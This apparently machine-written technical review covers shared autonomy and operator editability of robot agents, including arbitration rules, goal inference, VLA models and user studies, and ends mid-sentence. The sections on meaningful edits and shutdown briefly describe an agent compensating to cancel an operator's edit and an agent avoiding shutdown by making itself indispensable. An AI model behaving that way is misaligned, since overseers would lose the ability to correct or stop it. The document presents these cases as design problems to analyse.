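# Designing agents whose internal states remain meaningfully editable by human operators

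## What it means to edit an agent

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Many agents work under an operator, a person who supervises them while they run and has the right to change what they do. An operator can override an agent by replacing an action it proposed. An operator can also edit the agent by changing something it holds between observation and action, such as its estimate of the goal, a belief, a plan or the signals in its neural network. The agent then acts from the changed state. The effect of an override is visible at once, but an agent may go on behaving as before after an edit.

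*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines robot autonomy as the capacity to perceive an environment and act to achieve objectives without direct outside guidance. As a robot does more of its work without such guidance, an operator's influence depends more on what the operator can change inside it.

### The cup and the bowl

A person with limited use of their hands operates a robot arm with a joystick. A cup and a bowl stand side by side on the table. The operator wants the cup and pushes the joystick towards it, but from where the gripper starts, the bowl lies in almost the same direction. The software infers that the operator wants the bowl and moves the arm towards it.

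This is shared autonomy, the control of one machine by a person and an automated policy together. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, who start from a very similar scene with a tissue and a cup, describe how such an arm forms its view of the goal. The software keeps a probability for each candidate object and updates it after every joystick movement by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a goal ∝ (probability of this movement if that were the goal) × (old probability of the goal)

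Suppose the arm starts with even odds on whether the user wants the bowl or the cup, and under its model of the user, each push is 1.5 times as likely if the user wants the bowl as if they want the cup. After one push, the probability that the user wants the bowl is 60%. After four, it is 84%, although no single push was strong evidence.

Researchers have seen this failure in practice. *SARI* (2022), a paper on assistive arms, warns that when a person attempts a task the robot does not expect, the robot's assistance can overpower their commands and force the wrong task. In the user study of *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), a method that confidently assisted towards the wrong intent took users to an incorrect goal and kept them from pouring, though the paper reports this only anecdotally.

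### Where the operator can step in

The user of the arm could correct the mistake in at least five places. The most accessible is the executed action. The user can pull the joystick hard towards the cup and so change the movement that the motors carry out. An agent chooses its actions by a policy, a rule that selects an action based on what the agent observes. In current robots the policy is usually a trained neural network. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an arbitration rule to combine the operator's command with the policy's final action, without changing anything inside the policy. With this kind of correction, the gripper moves towards the cup, but the software's estimate for the bowl may still be 84%.

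Correcting the inferred goal is a deeper edit. If the user can tell the software, with a button or a spoken word, that the goal is the cup, the software updates its probabilities and bases every later movement on them.

Some models make decisions through a concept bottleneck, a layer of variables named after concepts people understand. A robotic arm built this way might choose its target using the variables "has a handle" and "is for drinking". The user, or a carer at a screen, could change "has a handle" from no to yes, and the model would compute the rest of its decision from the new value.

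The written plan belongs to a newer type of robot. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers start from a model trained on web images and text and adapt it to put out robot actions, usually as a short run of movements at a time. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) adds a restriction: the system must generate the control commands itself, which excludes models that merely pick from a menu of ready-made skills. Such a menu would have given the operator an obvious thing to change. Many VLAs supply a substitute, because they produce an intermediate step z before they move. It may be a line of text ("move the gripper above the bowl") or a path drawn across the camera image. Kadam and Parsa write the two-stage version as a product:

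P(movements) = P(z | images, instruction) × P(movements | images, joint positions, z)

The instruction appears only in the first factor, so the part that drives the motors receives the user's words only through z. A user who changes "bowl" to "cup" in z therefore changes everything that part receives about the request. But it also receives the images, and nothing in the equation guarantees that z outweighs them.

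The last kind of internal state is the neural activations. A neural network passes its input through many layers of simple units, and the activations are the numbers those units produce along the way. They change with every camera frame, while the weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed as the arm runs. If a researcher can find the pattern of activations that goes with "bowl", software can replace it with the pattern for "cup" while the arm is moving, a technique called activation steering.

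Every robot has an executed action and every neural network has activations, but an operator can edit a goal estimate, a named concept or a plan only if someone built the agent to have one. Gammelli and colleagues observe that end-to-end models increasingly blur the boundaries between perception, planning and control. Such a model may not store "the goal is the bowl" in any single place.

### How an agent comes to act as it does

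Whether a change takes hold depends a good deal on how the agent learned. A reward is a number that scores how well things are going. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, write the reward for a robot arm as

r = θ · φ − λ‖u‖²

Here φ lists features of the motion, such as how upright a mug is or how far it is from the table, and θ gives the weight of each. Changing θ therefore changes the arm's objective. The last term subtracts a penalty for the effort u that the person puts into pushing the arm.

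In reinforcement learning an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy so that the actions that led to more reward become more likely. Since the benefit of an action often comes later, many such agents also learn a value function, which *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes as a prediction of expected discounted future reward. For an action a in situation s it reads

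Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E is the average over what might happen and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after three steps adds about 0.73 to the value of the present action. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, point out that in shared control the goal is internal to the user, so their software works out the value of an action separately for each goal the user might have. A movement to the left may be excellent if the goal is the cup and useless if it is the bowl.

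VLAs usually learn by imitation first. People steer robots through tasks by remote control, and the network learns to reproduce their actions. According to Kadam and Parsa, one well-known model, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Reinforcement learning may follow. Both methods fit the policy to the situations that came up in training. If nobody edited the agent during training, its response to an edit is a by-product of whatever else it learned.

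### When an edit is meaningful

We call an edit meaningful if it meets six conditions. This is a working definition, not an established one. Each condition is followed by a description of how the arm would fail it.

1. The operator can read the state. Failure: the arm drifts towards cup and bowl alike, and the user cannot tell which of them it has settled on.
2. The change alters behaviour as intended. Failure: the user sets the goal to "cup" and the gripper closes on the bowl.
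3. The change leaves unrelated behaviour alone. Failure: the arm fetches the cup but no longer slows down near the user's face.
4. The change lasts as long as the operator intends. Failure: the user lets go of the joystick and the arm swings back to the bowl.
5. The agent does not compensate, that is, nothing in its behaviour or internal computation cancels the change. Failure: the user shifts the arm's target ten centimetres to the left, and the arm comes to aim ten centimetres further to the right.
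6. The agent still works without edits. Failure: the user stops correcting, and the arm hovers over the table and picks up nothing.

Operators need to be able to read the agent's state, and the evidence suggests that ordinary assistance serves this need badly. Liu and colleagues had 20 people steer a dot on a screen towards one of two closely spaced targets, stopped each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. With standard assistance, people named it correctly in 54 of 100 trials, about what guessing would give. When the robot instead chose movements that set one target apart from the other, they were correct in 96 or 99, depending on how strongly the robot favoured clear movements. Liu and colleagues did not directly test a robot that is confident and wrong, which is the case that matters for the cup and the bowl. They suggest that with such a robot, clear, assertive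 motion could make the error easier to see but also harder to resist.

A readable state also need not be the one that governs behaviour. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the scene in front of a robot fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the four policies they tested went for the originally named object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On real robots, two of these policies completed the new request in 5.8% and 3.3% of trials. Yet simple classifiers trained on the networks' internal signals could accurately identify the new target. An operator reading the classifiers' output would have seen the new target while the robot went for the old one. The researchers attribute the failure to training data in which a given scene nearly always came with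 the same target, so the policies could predict the task from the scene alone.

Pushing a robot's arm differs from changing its goal most clearly in how long the effect lasts. Losey and colleagues review the usual ways in which robots respond to physical contact: some resist the push, some yield to it, and some go limp. In all of them the robot returns to its planned path once the person lets go, because the push changed the arm's position but not the robot's objective, so the user has to keep pushing. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes the same problem in shared control, which corrects the motion for a while but leaves longer-term behaviour unchanged. A robot that learns from the push avoids this problem but may violate the condition about unrelated behaviour. People find it hard to correct only one aspect of the movement of an arm with many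 joints, and Losey and colleagues found that a robot that treats every aspect of a push as deliberate learns things that nobody meant to teach it.

Compensation needs its own condition because it is harder to remedy than an edit that has no effect. If the state the operator changed was never connected to the movement, the operator can edit a different state. If the agent cancels the change, a stronger edit may only produce stronger compensation. The agent need not intend this, since some learning rules produce compensation as a by-product. The last condition guards against the opposite fault, an agent that accepts every correction because it has come to depend on corrections. Losey and colleagues penalized the person's effort in the reward to stress that the robot should not rely on human guidance.

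### Instructions, retraining and the off switch

Editability is easy to confuse with obedience. An instruction is an input, which the policy still has to turn into a goal and then into movement. Jiang and colleagues changed the instructions but did not edit the internal states, so their result is a failure of obedience. It does not show whether the arm would have gone to the new object if someone had written that object directly into the activations. An arm could also follow every spoken request without being editable, in which case the user could correct a misheard request only by speaking again.

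Retraining changes the agent's weights, and with them its behaviour in all later situations. It also takes data. Kadam and Parsa report that several systems adapt to a new task with about 50 demonstrations, which is impressively few for learning a new skill but far too many for correcting one wrong reach. The line between retraining and editing is not perfectly sharp. The arm that revises θ after a push is learning in a sense, but the revision counts here as an edit because it changes an estimate during the task and leaves the rest of the arm's software as it was.

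AI safety research treats shutdown as part of corrigibility, the property of an agent that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) quotes this definition from earlier work and sets out three exact requirements for shutdown. The agent must shut down with certainty when the human asks. It must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that they ask whenever the expected outcome of letting it continue is worse than that of stopping it. It must also be cautious, so that stopping it does no harm on balance. A robotic arm that goes limp on command while holding hot tea over the user's lap meets the first requirement but isn't cautious. Without the caution requirement, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

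Carey and Everitt argue that solving shutdown is probably key to the general problem of correction, partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further changes. That is reasonable, but it leaves open what the operator does next. The user can stop the arm every time it moves toward the bowl, but if they can't change its goal estimate, it will head for the bowl again each time it restarts. Shutdown and editability do both need legibility. Carey and Everitt note that a person who knows more about what the agent will do can stay vigilant with fewer shutdown requests.

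### Meaningful human control

The word "meaningful" was already in use in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" for the principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observed that nobody had defined the phrase precisely, and proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may lack both the information and the options to influence what matters.

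Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of humans and the relevant facts of its surroundings. The test is whether its behaviour would have been different if those reasons or facts had been different. They illustrate a failure of this condition with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies very well but was actually detecting snow in the background. The robots of Jiang and colleagues fail in much the same way, relying on the familiar scene as the classifier relied on snow. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

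Tracking is close to the demand that an edit alter behaviour as intended, but it is broader. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons a system tracks need not be the operator's; those of a designer or a legislator may count. An arm that refuses every edit that would bring boiling water near the user's hand could be under meaningful human control, through its manufacturer's reasons, and still be uneditable in that respect. Their account also allows control by people who are far from the machine when it acts, whereas an edit needs an operator at run time. The six conditions, however, do not cover responsibility. An arm could meet all of them and still fail the tracing condition if the user, the carer and the manufacturer each assumed that one of the others understood what a changed goal would make it do.

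## Rules for combining the operator's and the agent's commands

The user of the robot arm pushes the joystick towards the cup, but the software estimates an 84% probability that the user wants the bowl and commands a movement towards it. Because the arm can make only one movement, an arbitration rule turns the two commands into one. The rule determines what the user can do when the software assigns a high probability to the wrong object.

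### Blending by confidence

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, brought decades of separate methods under one formula, now called linear blending:

executed command = α · (agent's command) + (1 − α) · (human's command)

The arbitration weight α is the agent's share of the combined command, from 0 for full human control to 1 for full autonomy. Many earlier systems are special cases of this blend. For example, a force field that pushes the arm away from obstacles has a constant α, while in a robot that finishes the grasp by itself once the hand is close enough, α jumps from 0 to 1.

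Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that α should depend on the agent's confidence in its prediction. Their simplest measure of confidence is

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is a distance beyond which confidence is zero. A timid rule raises α with confidence but stops short of full autonomy. An aggressive rule gives the agent full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that α should also reflect the robot's confidence in the user, meaning how easy the task is for that person. The journal version, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), adds the particulars of the user.

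The 2012 paper proves that, for all such blends, the user can always move the arm out of a standstill, with two exceptions. In one, the agent answers every possible command u with a command in the opposite direction, −ku, and α equals 1/(k + 1), so the two always cancel. In the other, the agent has full control and always commands no movement. An agent heading for the bowl does neither. But the guarantee covers only standstills, so an arm that carries on to the bowl at α = 1, whatever the user does, still satisfies it.

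A user who pushes straight back against the agent reverses the arm only when (1 − α) times the user's speed exceeds α times the agent's speed. If the two speeds are equal, α must be below 0.5. At α = 0.8, the user would have to command more than four times the agent's speed, which few joysticks allow.

Suppose the software sets α equal to c, measures d from the gripper and uses a D of 40 cm. The user is pushing fully away from the bowl. When the gripper is 30 cm from the bowl, α is 0.25 and the user can back out. At 20 cm the two commands cancel. At 10 cm α is 0.75, and the arm continues towards the bowl at half speed despite the user's push. The user's power to correct the mistake shrinks as the arm comes closer to completing it. Under a timid rule that caps α below 0.5, the user can back out at any distance.

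Dragan and Srinivasa's users could correct the robot more easily. The interface tracked the user's body, so a user could reach for the right object even while the robot's arm went to the wrong one. When the aggressive version headed for the wrong target, users quickly moved against it, the predictor's confidence fell, and the robot began to follow them again. The blending formula alone would not have protected users in that system; they were protected because the confidence measure responded to their opposition.

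### Takeover, equal blending and the cosine rule

A vision-language-action model may have no explicit goal estimate from which to compute a confidence. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared three rules that need only the two commands. In all three, α is 1 while the user's command is smaller than a tiny threshold, 0.001 in their units. Once the user's command exceeds it, the rules differ:

- Takeover: α = 0
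- Equal blending: α = 0.5
- Cosine rule: α = 1/(1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the user's command and the agent's. Its cosine is 1 when the commands point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so the agent's share grows with agreement, and the factor of 6 makes the change steep.

The table shows what the arm does when both commands ask for full speed.

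| Angle between the commands | Takeover | Equal blending | Cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180° (opposite) | User's movement | Arm stops | α = 0.25%; user's direction at 99.5% of full speed |
| 90° (right angles) | User's movement | Halfway between, at 71% of full speed | α = 50%; same as equal blending |
| 20° | User's movement | Halfway between, 10° off the user's line | α = 99.6%; almost exactly the agent's movement |
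| 0° (full agreement) | The movement both asked for | The same | α = 99.75%; the same |

When the agent is confidently wrong, takeover lets the user reverse the arm at once, and the cosine rule effectively does too. Equal blending lets the user stop the arm but not reverse it. One of Zhou and colleagues' simulated tasks required users to move steadily against the policy, and they suggest this is why equal blending did not reduce workload in simulation.

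The 20° row is the case of the cup and the bowl. The cosine rule works badly there because it measures only disagreement about direction, and the user and the agent can be heading for different objects in almost the same direction. Suppose the gripper starts 55 cm in front of the bowl and the cup stands 20 cm to the side of the bowl. The directions to the two objects differ by 20°, so a user who steers straight for the cup appears to agree with the agent, and the agent keeps nearly all the control. When the gripper is 5 cm from the bowl, the directions still differ by only 76° and the agent's share is 81%. To gain the larger share at that point, the user has to push at more than a right angle to the agent's movement, which means aiming more than 14° wide of the cup.

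### Assistance when the goal is uncertain

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) raises two objections to blending. First, blending combines two decisions without evaluating the result. If the user steers left around a jug and the agent steers right, either movement is safe, but their average hits the jug. Second, blending systems usually wait until they are confident of a single goal before assisting. In the paper's test with a feeding robot, a blending system assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and took 29.4 seconds to reach its confidence threshold.

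Their alternative, which they developed from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), never settles on one goal. It keeps a probability p(g) for every goal g and chooses the assisting action with the lowest expected cost:

a* = the action a that minimizes Σ p(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

In this formula, x is the position of the arm, u is the user's command, and Q_g is the total cost still to come if the goal is g and the robot adds action a now. Finding the optimal action would mean planning for everything the software might later learn about the goal, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the goal will be known for certain at the next step. The cost is then an average over the goals, which the software can recompute 50 times a second. As a result, the robot never moves in order to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues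 accept this limitation because a user who is steering supplies that information anyway.

The arm then executes u + a*. The user's command enters at full strength, and no factor of (1 − α) shrinks it.

With this cost function, the assistance pulls an arm that is still far from every object towards each one in proportion to its probability. While the cup and the bowl lie in nearly the same direction, the assistance is almost at full strength and is useful whichever the user wants. Suppose instead that the gripper is midway between them and the bowl has a probability of 84%. The pulls then partly cancel, leaving 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68 of full assistance towards the bowl. If assistance and joystick have the same top speed, a full push towards the cup still moves the arm that way at 0.32 of full speed. If the software is certain that the user wants the bowl, the same push only stops the arm, but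 unless that certainty is absolute, further pushes would reduce it, because every push also shifts the probabilities.

Two design choices protect the user here. The software counts only the user's commands as evidence about the goal. If it also counted the arm's movement, its own assistance towards the bowl would increase its confidence that the bowl was the goal. The assistance also fades as the gripper gets close to a probable target, so that the user can adjust the final position. Distance-based confidence instead gives the agent the most control at the end.

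### Screening the user's command

*Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) distinguishes blending, which combines the two commands in parallel, from what it calls policy shaping, which puts them in series. In policy shaping, the user's command goes into the agent, and only the agent's output reaches the motors. This avoids the problem of the jug, because the agent evaluates the movement the robot will actually make. It also makes the user's influence depend on how the agent evaluates the command.

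Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained such an agent with a value function, the prediction of future reward described earlier. The agent discards every action whose value is too low and executes the remaining one that is most similar to the user's. An action a is acceptable if

Q′(a) ≥ (1 − t) · Q′(a*)

where a* is the action the agent rates best and Q′ is an action's value minus that of the worst action available. The paper calls the tolerance t "α", but it runs the opposite way from the arbitration weight: at t = 1 every user command passes, and at t = 0 only the agent's favourite does. The authors preferred the nearest acceptable action to the best one because people steer by watching the effect of what they do. If the machine keeps ignoring them, their commands get worse.

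Suppose the agent assigns a Q′ of 10 to moving towards the bowl, 7 to moving straight ahead, 3 to moving towards the cup and 0 to moving backwards. With t = 0.6, the cutoff is 4. If the user pushes towards the cup, that action scores below the cutoff, so the arm moves straight ahead if that is the nearest acceptable action. The user cannot move the arm backwards at any tolerance below 1, because the agent rates that action worst, and the worst action always scores 0 while the cutoff is always above 0.

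The agent can avoid this by learning that a push towards the cup makes the cup the more valuable target, since it receives the user's command as an observation. But what it learns depends on the user it trained with. Reddy and colleagues tested their agents in Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot must land a spacecraft between two flags. One simulated pilot only signalled the direction of the landing site and never fired the main engine. With an agent trained on this pilot, the spacecraft landed correctly in 46% of episodes. When the same pilot flew with agents trained on two other kinds of pilot, it landed correctly in 0% and 10% of episodes.

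A much blunter rule gives a firmer guarantee by limiting how many times the agent may replace the user's action in one episode. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021) study this limit, which they call a budget, in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*. Once the agent has used up its budget, the software executes whatever the user commands. On a machine that acts 50 times a second, a budget of 100 limits a wrong agent to two seconds of interference, however confident it is. But those two seconds can come at any time, and they are enough to knock over a cup. The user then also gets no help for the rest of the episode. The paper's softer version penalizes the agent for each intervention, with the penalty tuned to keep the average number below a target, so the number in any particular episode has no limit.

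### Pulling the command towards expert behaviour

Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *To the Noise and Back*, use a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from data. They trained it on the actions of expert policies, with the experts' goals hidden. At run time the software adds noise to the user's command,

noisy command = √ᾱ · (user's command) + √(1 − ᾱ) · (random noise)

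and the network removes the noise again, step by step. Since it has seen only expert actions, the result looks more like something an expert would do. The factor ᾱ, unrelated to the arbitration weight, falls as the software adds more noise. A setting γ fixes how far the process goes. At γ = 0 the user's command passes unchanged. At γ = 1 the noise wipes it out, and the network produces an expert action that has nothing to do with what the user did.

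The paper adapts a bound on how far the executed command can stray from the user's. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

‖executed − user's‖² ≤ σ² (Kσ² + n + 2√(−n · ln δ) − 2 ln δ)

where σ is the noise level, n is the number of dimensions of the command and K limits the size of the network's noise estimates. For a three-dimensional command and a probability of 95%, the permitted distance is at least 3.9σ. The bound can therefore rule out a reversal of the user's full-speed command only if σ is below about a quarter of that speed. Other researchers derived it for a slightly different kind of diffusion, and Yoneda and colleagues rely on the two kinds sharing the same mathematical intuition, so it is a guide rather than a strict guarantee.

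This agent doesn't estimate the goal, so it can't be confident in a wrong estimate. It can fail in a similar way if the experts in its demonstrations always went for the bowl, because the method assumes that the training data includes the behaviour the user wants. When the demonstrations covered two goals and the user always wanted the left one, raising γ at first brought more runs to the left goal, but close to γ = 1 the runs split evenly between left and right.

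McMahan and colleagues kept the diffusion model but restricted when it may act. Their rule, Interventional Diffusion Assistance, uses the goal-by-goal values described earlier to compare the model's action with the user's:

A = average over all goals g of sign[Q(model's action, g) − Q(user's action, g)]

The model's action replaces the user's only if A = 1, meaning it is better for every possible goal. If the possible goals are the cup and the bowl, a movement towards the bowl is better for the bowl but worse for the cup, so A is 0 and the arm executes the user's push. The rule uses no probabilities, so the result is the same whether the software would have given the bowl a probability of 84% or 99.9%. Of the learned rules, this one best protects the user against a mistaken goal estimate.

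McMahan and colleagues also prove that a near-optimal user does no worse with the assistance than alone, and that a very poor user does no worse than the model. In a simulated reaching task, an expert pilot hit 18.8 targets a minute both alone and with the restricted model. The same expert hit none when the diffusion model was always active at γ = 0.2. This protection depends on the list of goals and the value function. If the user wants a spoon that is not on the list, the software may rate a good movement as worse for every goal on the list. With invented goals in place of the real ones, the rule still raised a noisy pilot's rate from 1.6 targets a minute to 2.9, compared with 3.3 with the real goals.

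### BlenDAgger

The most elaborate blending rule comes from work on training robots. In HG-DAgger, a standard method, a person watches a policy run and takes full control when it goes wrong, and the developers then retrain the policy on the corrections. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, replaced the full takeover with a blend. Their rule calculates α separately for horizontal movement, vertical movement and rotation, since people rarely control all of these at once. It uses three quantities:

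- S, the cosine of the angle between the two commands
- C, the policy's confidence, which is high when the current camera images resemble its training data
- M, the size of the user's command, from 0 to 1

The rule passes S and C through the same steep curve and multiplies the results:

f(w, M) = 1/(1 + exp(−10 · (w − M − 0.5)))

target α = f(S, M) · f(C, M)

The software then moves α half of the remaining way to its target at each step, so that control does not change hands abruptly.

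Because M counts against both S and C, pushing harder always gives the user more control. This largely fixes the weakness of the cosine rule. If the cup and the bowl are 20° apart and the policy has full confidence (C = 1), the agent's target share is 87% when the user pushes towards the cup at a fifth of full strength, 18% at half strength and below 0.01% at full strength. When the two commands are at right angles, the agent's share is below 1% for any push, and when they are opposite it is practically zero. A user who pushes hard can therefore override a confidently wrong agent in any direction.

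The confidence term contributes little to this because it measures how familiar the scene looks. It helps when the scene is unfamiliar, but a policy can also head for the wrong object in a very familiar scene, as the robots of Jiang and colleagues did. The term then still gives the agent a large share of the combined command.

Smith and colleagues measured how long users needed to regain control, defined as the time from the start of an intervention until the robot's movement was within 20% of the commanded direction and speed. The median was 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger, 0.15 with full takeover and 1.15 with a fixed α of 0.5. The last figure may make equal blending look better than it is. At α = 0.5, the executed command is within 20% of the user's only when the policy's own command is within 40% of the user's, so part of the delay is presumably the time the policy's command took to get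 that close. Using only the size of the push gave 1.02 seconds and using only agreement gave 0.85, so BlenDAgger's speed comes from combining the two.

The main purpose, however, was to train better policies. Two of the authors supplied corrections over five rounds, and the team then tested the retrained policies without a human.

| Task | Success after BlenDAgger | Success after HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|
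| Stowing a can in a cupboard (real robot) | 70% | 40% |
| Scooping almonds into a bag (real robot) | 50% | 15% |
| Preparing coffee (simulation) | 27% | 19% |
| Thawing food in a microwave (simulation) | 12% | 5% |
| Picking and placing a lemon (simulation) | about 90% | about 90% |

Each real-robot figure comes from only 20 runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, though BlenDAgger led in every round on both real tasks. The robot's commands changed 57% more smoothly at the start and end of interventions, and the corrected movements were 14% more similar to the training data, which may explain part of the gain.

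Fourteen novices also tried both methods. With BlenDAgger, they finished the tasks faster and spent less time intervening, but the study found no clear difference in workload. Policies trained on the novices' corrections did better with BlenDAgger in three of four comparisons, although they improved less than those trained by the authors.

The exact formula seems to matter less for training than for control. On the coffee task, after three rounds, policies trained with the full rule succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 15% for a fixed α of 0.5 and 5% for full takeover. Smith and colleagues conclude that blending itself accounts for most of the improvement, and that the full rule's three terms mainly let the user regain control quickly. A designer who considered only the trained policy's success might therefore choose the fixed blend, even though it takes more than five times as long as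 the full rule to respond to the user.

### Letting go of the joystick

These tests of reversal all assume that the user pushes. Someone who notices a child's hand beside the bowl may instead let go, expecting the arm to stop, but under most of these rules it keeps moving. Zhou and colleagues' three rules all treat a released joystick as consent and return α to 1. With takeover or the cosine rule, the user can nearly hold the arm still by pushing very gently against its movement, but with equal blending the arm continues at almost half speed. BlenDAgger also returns control to the policy when the intervention ends. In Javdani and colleagues' system, an arm that receives no input keeps moving towards the position with the lowest expected cost.

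Yoneda and colleagues' results show how strong this effect can be. In a task where a robot arm had to push a block into one of two zones, one simulated pilot sent only zero commands. Without assistance, the block never reached either zone. With assistance at γ = 0.2, a modest setting, it ended up in one of the zones in about 93% of episodes. Interventional Diffusion Assistance may also step in because the user has stopped, since standing still is usually worse than making progress for every goal on the list.

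In their study with human players, Reddy and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by giving "do nothing" its own key. When the player pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0, which gave the agent full control. The "do nothing" command still had to pass the value test, at a tolerance of 0.6. Of the rules described here, only Tan and colleagues' budget guarantees that a command to do nothing will eventually take effect, and only once the agent has used up its interventions. An arm that uses any of the other rules needs a stop button that bypasses arbitration, which would meet the first of Carey and Everitt's requirements for shutdown.

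With most of these rules, as with physical pushes, the correction ends when the user lets go. Javdani and colleagues' rule is an exception because the user's input also changes the goal probabilities. Zhou and colleagues make a small exception for the gripper. After the user opens or closes it, the policy cannot undo this until it has output a change command twice in simulation, or until five seconds have passed on the real robot.

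## What user studies of shared control find

A designer can calculate whether an arbitration rule lets a user turn the arm back from the bowl, but needs user studies to learn whether people finish more tasks with the rule than without it, and whether they want its help. These studies mostly find that help improves performance, but for more than fifteen years their findings have differed on how much help people want.

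### Novices, experts and an unreliable policy

Zhou and colleagues tested takeover, equal blending and the cosine rule with 14 able-bodied people aged 18 to 37, who steered a robot arm with a gamepad. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects into drawers. Thirteen of them also used the real arm to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam. Each person tried each task three times with each rule and three times without any help (teleoperation). They did not know which method was active. The agent's commands came from a VLA that failed nearly every attempt on its own.

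The workload scores come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Workload, simulation | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Cosine rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
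| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

On the real arm, the person and the policy each failed most of the time alone, but together they succeeded in about two thirds of attempts or more. The person steered for less than half of the time. In simulation, only the cosine rule clearly beat teleoperation. Takeover came close (p = 0.067), but equal blending, which doesn't let users reverse the arm, brought no gain. When equal blending succeeded, though, it was faster in both settings than teleoperation and the other two rules, so it may work well as long as the person and the policy agree.

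Participants also ranked the methods. In simulation, the cosine rule received seven of the 14 first-place rankings and takeover received six. On the real arm, takeover received six of 13, equal blending four, the cosine rule three and teleoperation none. Zhou and colleagues tested each rule against teleoperation but not against the other rules, so these results do not show that takeover is better than the cosine rule on a real arm.

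Help matters more when steering unaided is harder. In ten simulated tasks, an expert succeeded in 98.8% of attempts by teleoperation and in 92.6% to 97.4% with the three rules. But successful attempts with the rules took 11 to 13 seconds on average, compared with 46 by teleoperation, and the expert had to steer for at most 30% of the steps. An expert in the same room as a real arm never failed without help, while equal blending failed in a fifth of the attempts to close a drawer. Novices who watched through a webcam had much more to gain. Corrections also add less when the policy is already good. In a simulated kitchen, the policy completed 91.3% of subtasks alone and 94.9% with corrections under the cosine rule.

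Zhou and colleagues also tested the system at the home of a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who had injured his spinal cord 20 years earlier and was very experienced with robot arms. He operated large joysticks with his remaining shoulder movement. With help, his success rate in simulation rose by 8.3% and his times fell by 16.9%. On the real arm, his times fell by 15.5% and his success rate stayed the same. He still ranked teleoperation first in both settings. His workload scores fit that ranking on the real arm (27.5 for teleoperation and 36.7 to 44.2 with help) but not in simulation (39.2 for teleoperation, 25.0 for takeover and 28.3 for the cosine rule). Zhou and colleagues suggest that his unusual skill explains the preference, and note that they gave him no training with the assistance.

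### The sense of agency

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling that one's own actions change events in the world. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured how it varies with α. They had 24 people steer a robot arm towards objects with a joystick, and set α without telling them its value. After one grasp at each of five levels (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), participants rated four statements on a five-point scale, including one that the arm had moved as if obeying their will.

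Ratings of the sense of agency fell on all four statements as α rose. The paper's test statistics imply that α accounts for roughly 41% to 63% of the variation in the ranked ratings, which is a large effect. Most of the fall came between α = 0.25 and 0.75, and ratings did not differ reliably between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Performance improved as α rose, with the arm taking shorter paths. Across all grasps, the sense of agency correlated with path length at r = 0.52, but α changed both, so the correlation does not show that feeling in control makes people inefficient. The tests treat all 120 sets of ratings as independent, although each person supplied five, so they somewhat overstate the statistical certainty.

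Participants lost this feeling of control even though the help was correct. The software always had the right target, so it never pulled them towards the wrong object. They set the arm's speed with the joystick at every level of α and could stop the arm at any time by letting go, unlike users of arms programmed to treat a released joystick as consent to keep moving. At α = 1 the agent took over only the direction of movement, and that was enough to make participants feel that they were no longer in control.

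Collier and colleagues propose a way to estimate this loss while the arm is running. Their disagreement angle is the angle between the movement the user commands and the movement the arm makes:

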